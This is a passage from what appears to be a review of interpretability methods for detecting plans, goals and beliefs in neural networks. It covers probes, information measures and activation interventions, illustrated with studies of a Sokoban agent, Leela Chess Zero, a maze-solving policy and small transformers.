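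It is also easier to estimate. For linear predictors with limited weights, Xu and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. Their bound depends on the lengths of the vectors but not directly on the number of units.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort reading takes. They imagine a sender who has the activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method:

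1. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without compressing them.
2. Both sides train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and both sides then retrain.
4. They repeat this until the sender has transmitted every label.

With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ log₂(1 / p(next batch | probe trained on earlier batches))

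If the activations represent the property in a simple way, the probe learns it early and the total code length is short. On ELMo's first layer, a probe was 97.5 percent accurate for real part-of-speech labels and 91.9 percent for random ones, but the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Without compression, the labels take about 5,100 kilobits. In the layer below, the probe was more accurate for random labels (96.3 percent) than for real ones (93.7 percent), but the code was still shorter for the real labels, at 173 kilobits against 302.

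### Present but not used

Suppose two units both encode a network's goal, but later layers use only the first. A probe can read the goal perfectly from the second unit, although deleting that unit doesn't change the network's output. Usable information and description length would also be the same for both units. A researcher has to intervene on the units to find out which one the network uses.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how interventions can mislead. If a network stores two copies of a goal and later layers can use either one, deleting a single copy has little effect, so each looks unimportant even though deleting both has a large effect. Setting a head's output to zero can also create activations that never occur in normal use, and performance may fall for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over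 many inputs reduces this risk. Another option is activation patching, which copies in the activations from a run on a different input.

### A Sokoban agent with a readable plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete case for a plan inside a trained policy. It studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is recurrent, with three layers, and runs three rounds of computation before each move. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game to plan with. Each layer has 32 channels, each with one activation per square of the 8 × 8 board.

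They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never", and used only the 32 activations for that square, so it had 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 games, tested them on 1,000 others, and compared them with probes that used the board itself as input. The probes on activations did far better. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares hardly improved them, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

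The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved with each extra round of computation. In some examples, the network first produced a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers describe this process as a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

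They then changed the network's plan. To make the network represent a square as, say, "left", they added the probe's weights for "left" to the network's activations at that square. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player and 200 with a short and a long route for a box, and tried to make the network solve each level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with the weights of untrained probes. The table gives the success rates.

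| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely, but the plan clearly influences behaviour. This network has most of what defines agent-like structure: it takes the board as input, keeps a plan as an internal state, and acts on that plan. The evidence that it rejects plans because of their consequences is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples.

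Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described much of the missing mechanism in a closely related network. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold planned paths, which they could read without a probe. The network's weights extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

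To test the labels, they deleted what the channels had carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered the share by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels alone does not explain the difference. Editing the channels that track box movements redirected the next action in 86.3 percent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 percent achieved with a probe. They found similar channels in four other networks trained separately.

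The plan takes up well over half of this network's channels, so a method that assumes an agent is a small, separate cluster would have trouble finding it.

### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a larger network, the 109-million-parameter transformer in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but the researchers used the network alone. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

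They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not. They hypothesized that the network stores a future move on the square where the piece will land. They focused on the third move, which is the player's second and comes after the opponent's reply.

First, they changed each position slightly, such as by adding a piece, so that the best move was different. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. The largest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55.

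They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This connection is one of about 1.5 million attention values, but setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Deleting it had a much larger effect than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, against 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

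These experiments show look-ahead along one line of play, but a planner should also compare alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. It can process information about moves up to the seventh, which appears to be near its limit, though this distance depends heavily on the position.

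A working planner inside a network may not determine the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer of the same network into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still occurred in these puzzles. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and deleting the connection that Jenner and colleagues found still made the correct move less likely.

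The later layers had overridden the solution in favour of safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations away from this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong. A separate output of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97 percent of these puzzles. So one part of the network computes where moves lead, but another part can determine the final move on different grounds.

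### Two goals in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal instead of a plan. In training, their 3.5-million-parameter network learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted where it went with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

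Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the activations in one layer and found that 11 of its 128 channels tracked the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

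Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. This did not always work, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues did not find a similar set of channels for the corner. The corner never moves, so no activation needs to track its position, and a probe for its location would have only one label to learn. Probes therefore have the same weakness as the information measures, because both depend on variation. Researchers can still study a fixed goal through behaviour, as Mini and colleagues did by moving the cheese away from the corner.

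### Language models

Finding goals in language models is harder because researchers rarely have labels like those a game board provides. The strongest example is the coding model described earlier, because there is causal evidence that it uses its encoding of the next sub-task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also combines probes with patching, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When the researchers patch hidden states from the models' step-by-step reasoning into another run, some states recover the correct answer, and the probes predict which ones will. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well by detecting only a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better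 than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The probes therefore detect something about solving the task beyond position, but a state that helps solve a task need not contain a goal.

A more ambitious approach is to train a probe to detect goal-directedness itself. Xu and Rivera, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, trained classifiers on activations from networks that had learned from either sparse or dense feedback, treating sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Such a classifier might recognise only the type of feedback. Testing this would require networks that learned from sparse feedback but pursue no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard say their objection about how precisely anyone can specify a goal applies to these probes too.

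### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

Information theory can also help by predicting what a probe should find. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from sources whose hidden workings they knew. An ideal observer of such a source keeps a belief, which is a probability for each of its hidden states, and updates it after every token:

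new belief in state j ∝ Σ (old belief in state i) × P(token, then state j | state i)

The sum runs over all states i, and the new beliefs are scaled to add up to 1. One of their sources repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, depending on which of these comes next. An observer who starts without knowing the state would have these beliefs:

| Tokens so far | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
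|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens, so an ideal predictor has to distinguish them.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For another three-state source, Mess3, the theory predicts that these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number residual stream to the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared. The fractal emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the map to 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the map could not have produced the pattern from arbitrary activations.

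They also tested the stream of two coin tosses followed by their XOR, which has 36 possible beliefs. The map recovered these beliefs only when it used all the layers together. Distances between the ideal beliefs matched distances in the transformer's representation with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The transformer had therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

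This test is more demanding than most probes face, because the theory predicted a complicated shape in advance. But it requires knowing the process that generated the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text. The linear map also shows that the beliefs are present without showing that the transformer uses them, and if it does use them, it uses them for prediction. A capable agent also needs to keep track of its surroundings, so finding such beliefs would not distinguish an agent from a system that only predicts.

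### The approaches side by side

| | Information measures | Linear probes | Interventions guided by a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher must guess | Which variables and time step to use | A property to look for, with labelled examples | Which activations matter and how changing them will affect behaviour |
| Output | A score for a set of units or a connection | A way to read the property from the activations | A measured change in behaviour |
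| Cost | Grows steeply with the number of units considered together | Labelled data and a short training run for each layer | Extra runs of the network; about a day of computing for the original chess study |
| Typical false positives | Clocks, XOR gates and units that change slowly | Information the network never uses, or a task the probe has learned itself | Damage from unnatural activations |
| Scale reached | Language models, but only two heads at a time | Language models with billions of parameters | Language models with billions of parameters |
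| Causal evidence | None from recordings; some measures set states at random | None | Direct, for the inputs tested |

Probes and interventions have a better record than information-theoretic measures so far, but the game studies tested them under favorable conditions. Researchers could use the rules of Sokoban and chess to get an idea of what a plan should look like, and they could take labels from finished games or known solutions. A researcher who suspects that a language model has some unknown goal has no such rules or labels. A probe for one particular goal would miss every other goal, and might also respond when the model is only describing a character who has that goal. An information-theoretic measure that worked would be most useful in this situation.

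Some studies have applied an information measure to a network and also intervened on it, for example by deleting synergistic attention heads. But no study described here used both a measure proposed for finding agents and a probe for a plan or goal on the same network.

The Sokoban network would be a good place to start because its weights are public and researchers already know which channels hold the plan. Researchers could score all 96 channels by synergy, transfer entropy or predictive information, and check whether the 59 path channels score highest. Picking channels at random would be right 61 percent of the time, so a useful measure would have to do clearly better. They could then score a network of the same design trained only to predict the next board, to see whether the measure detects planning or just memory.
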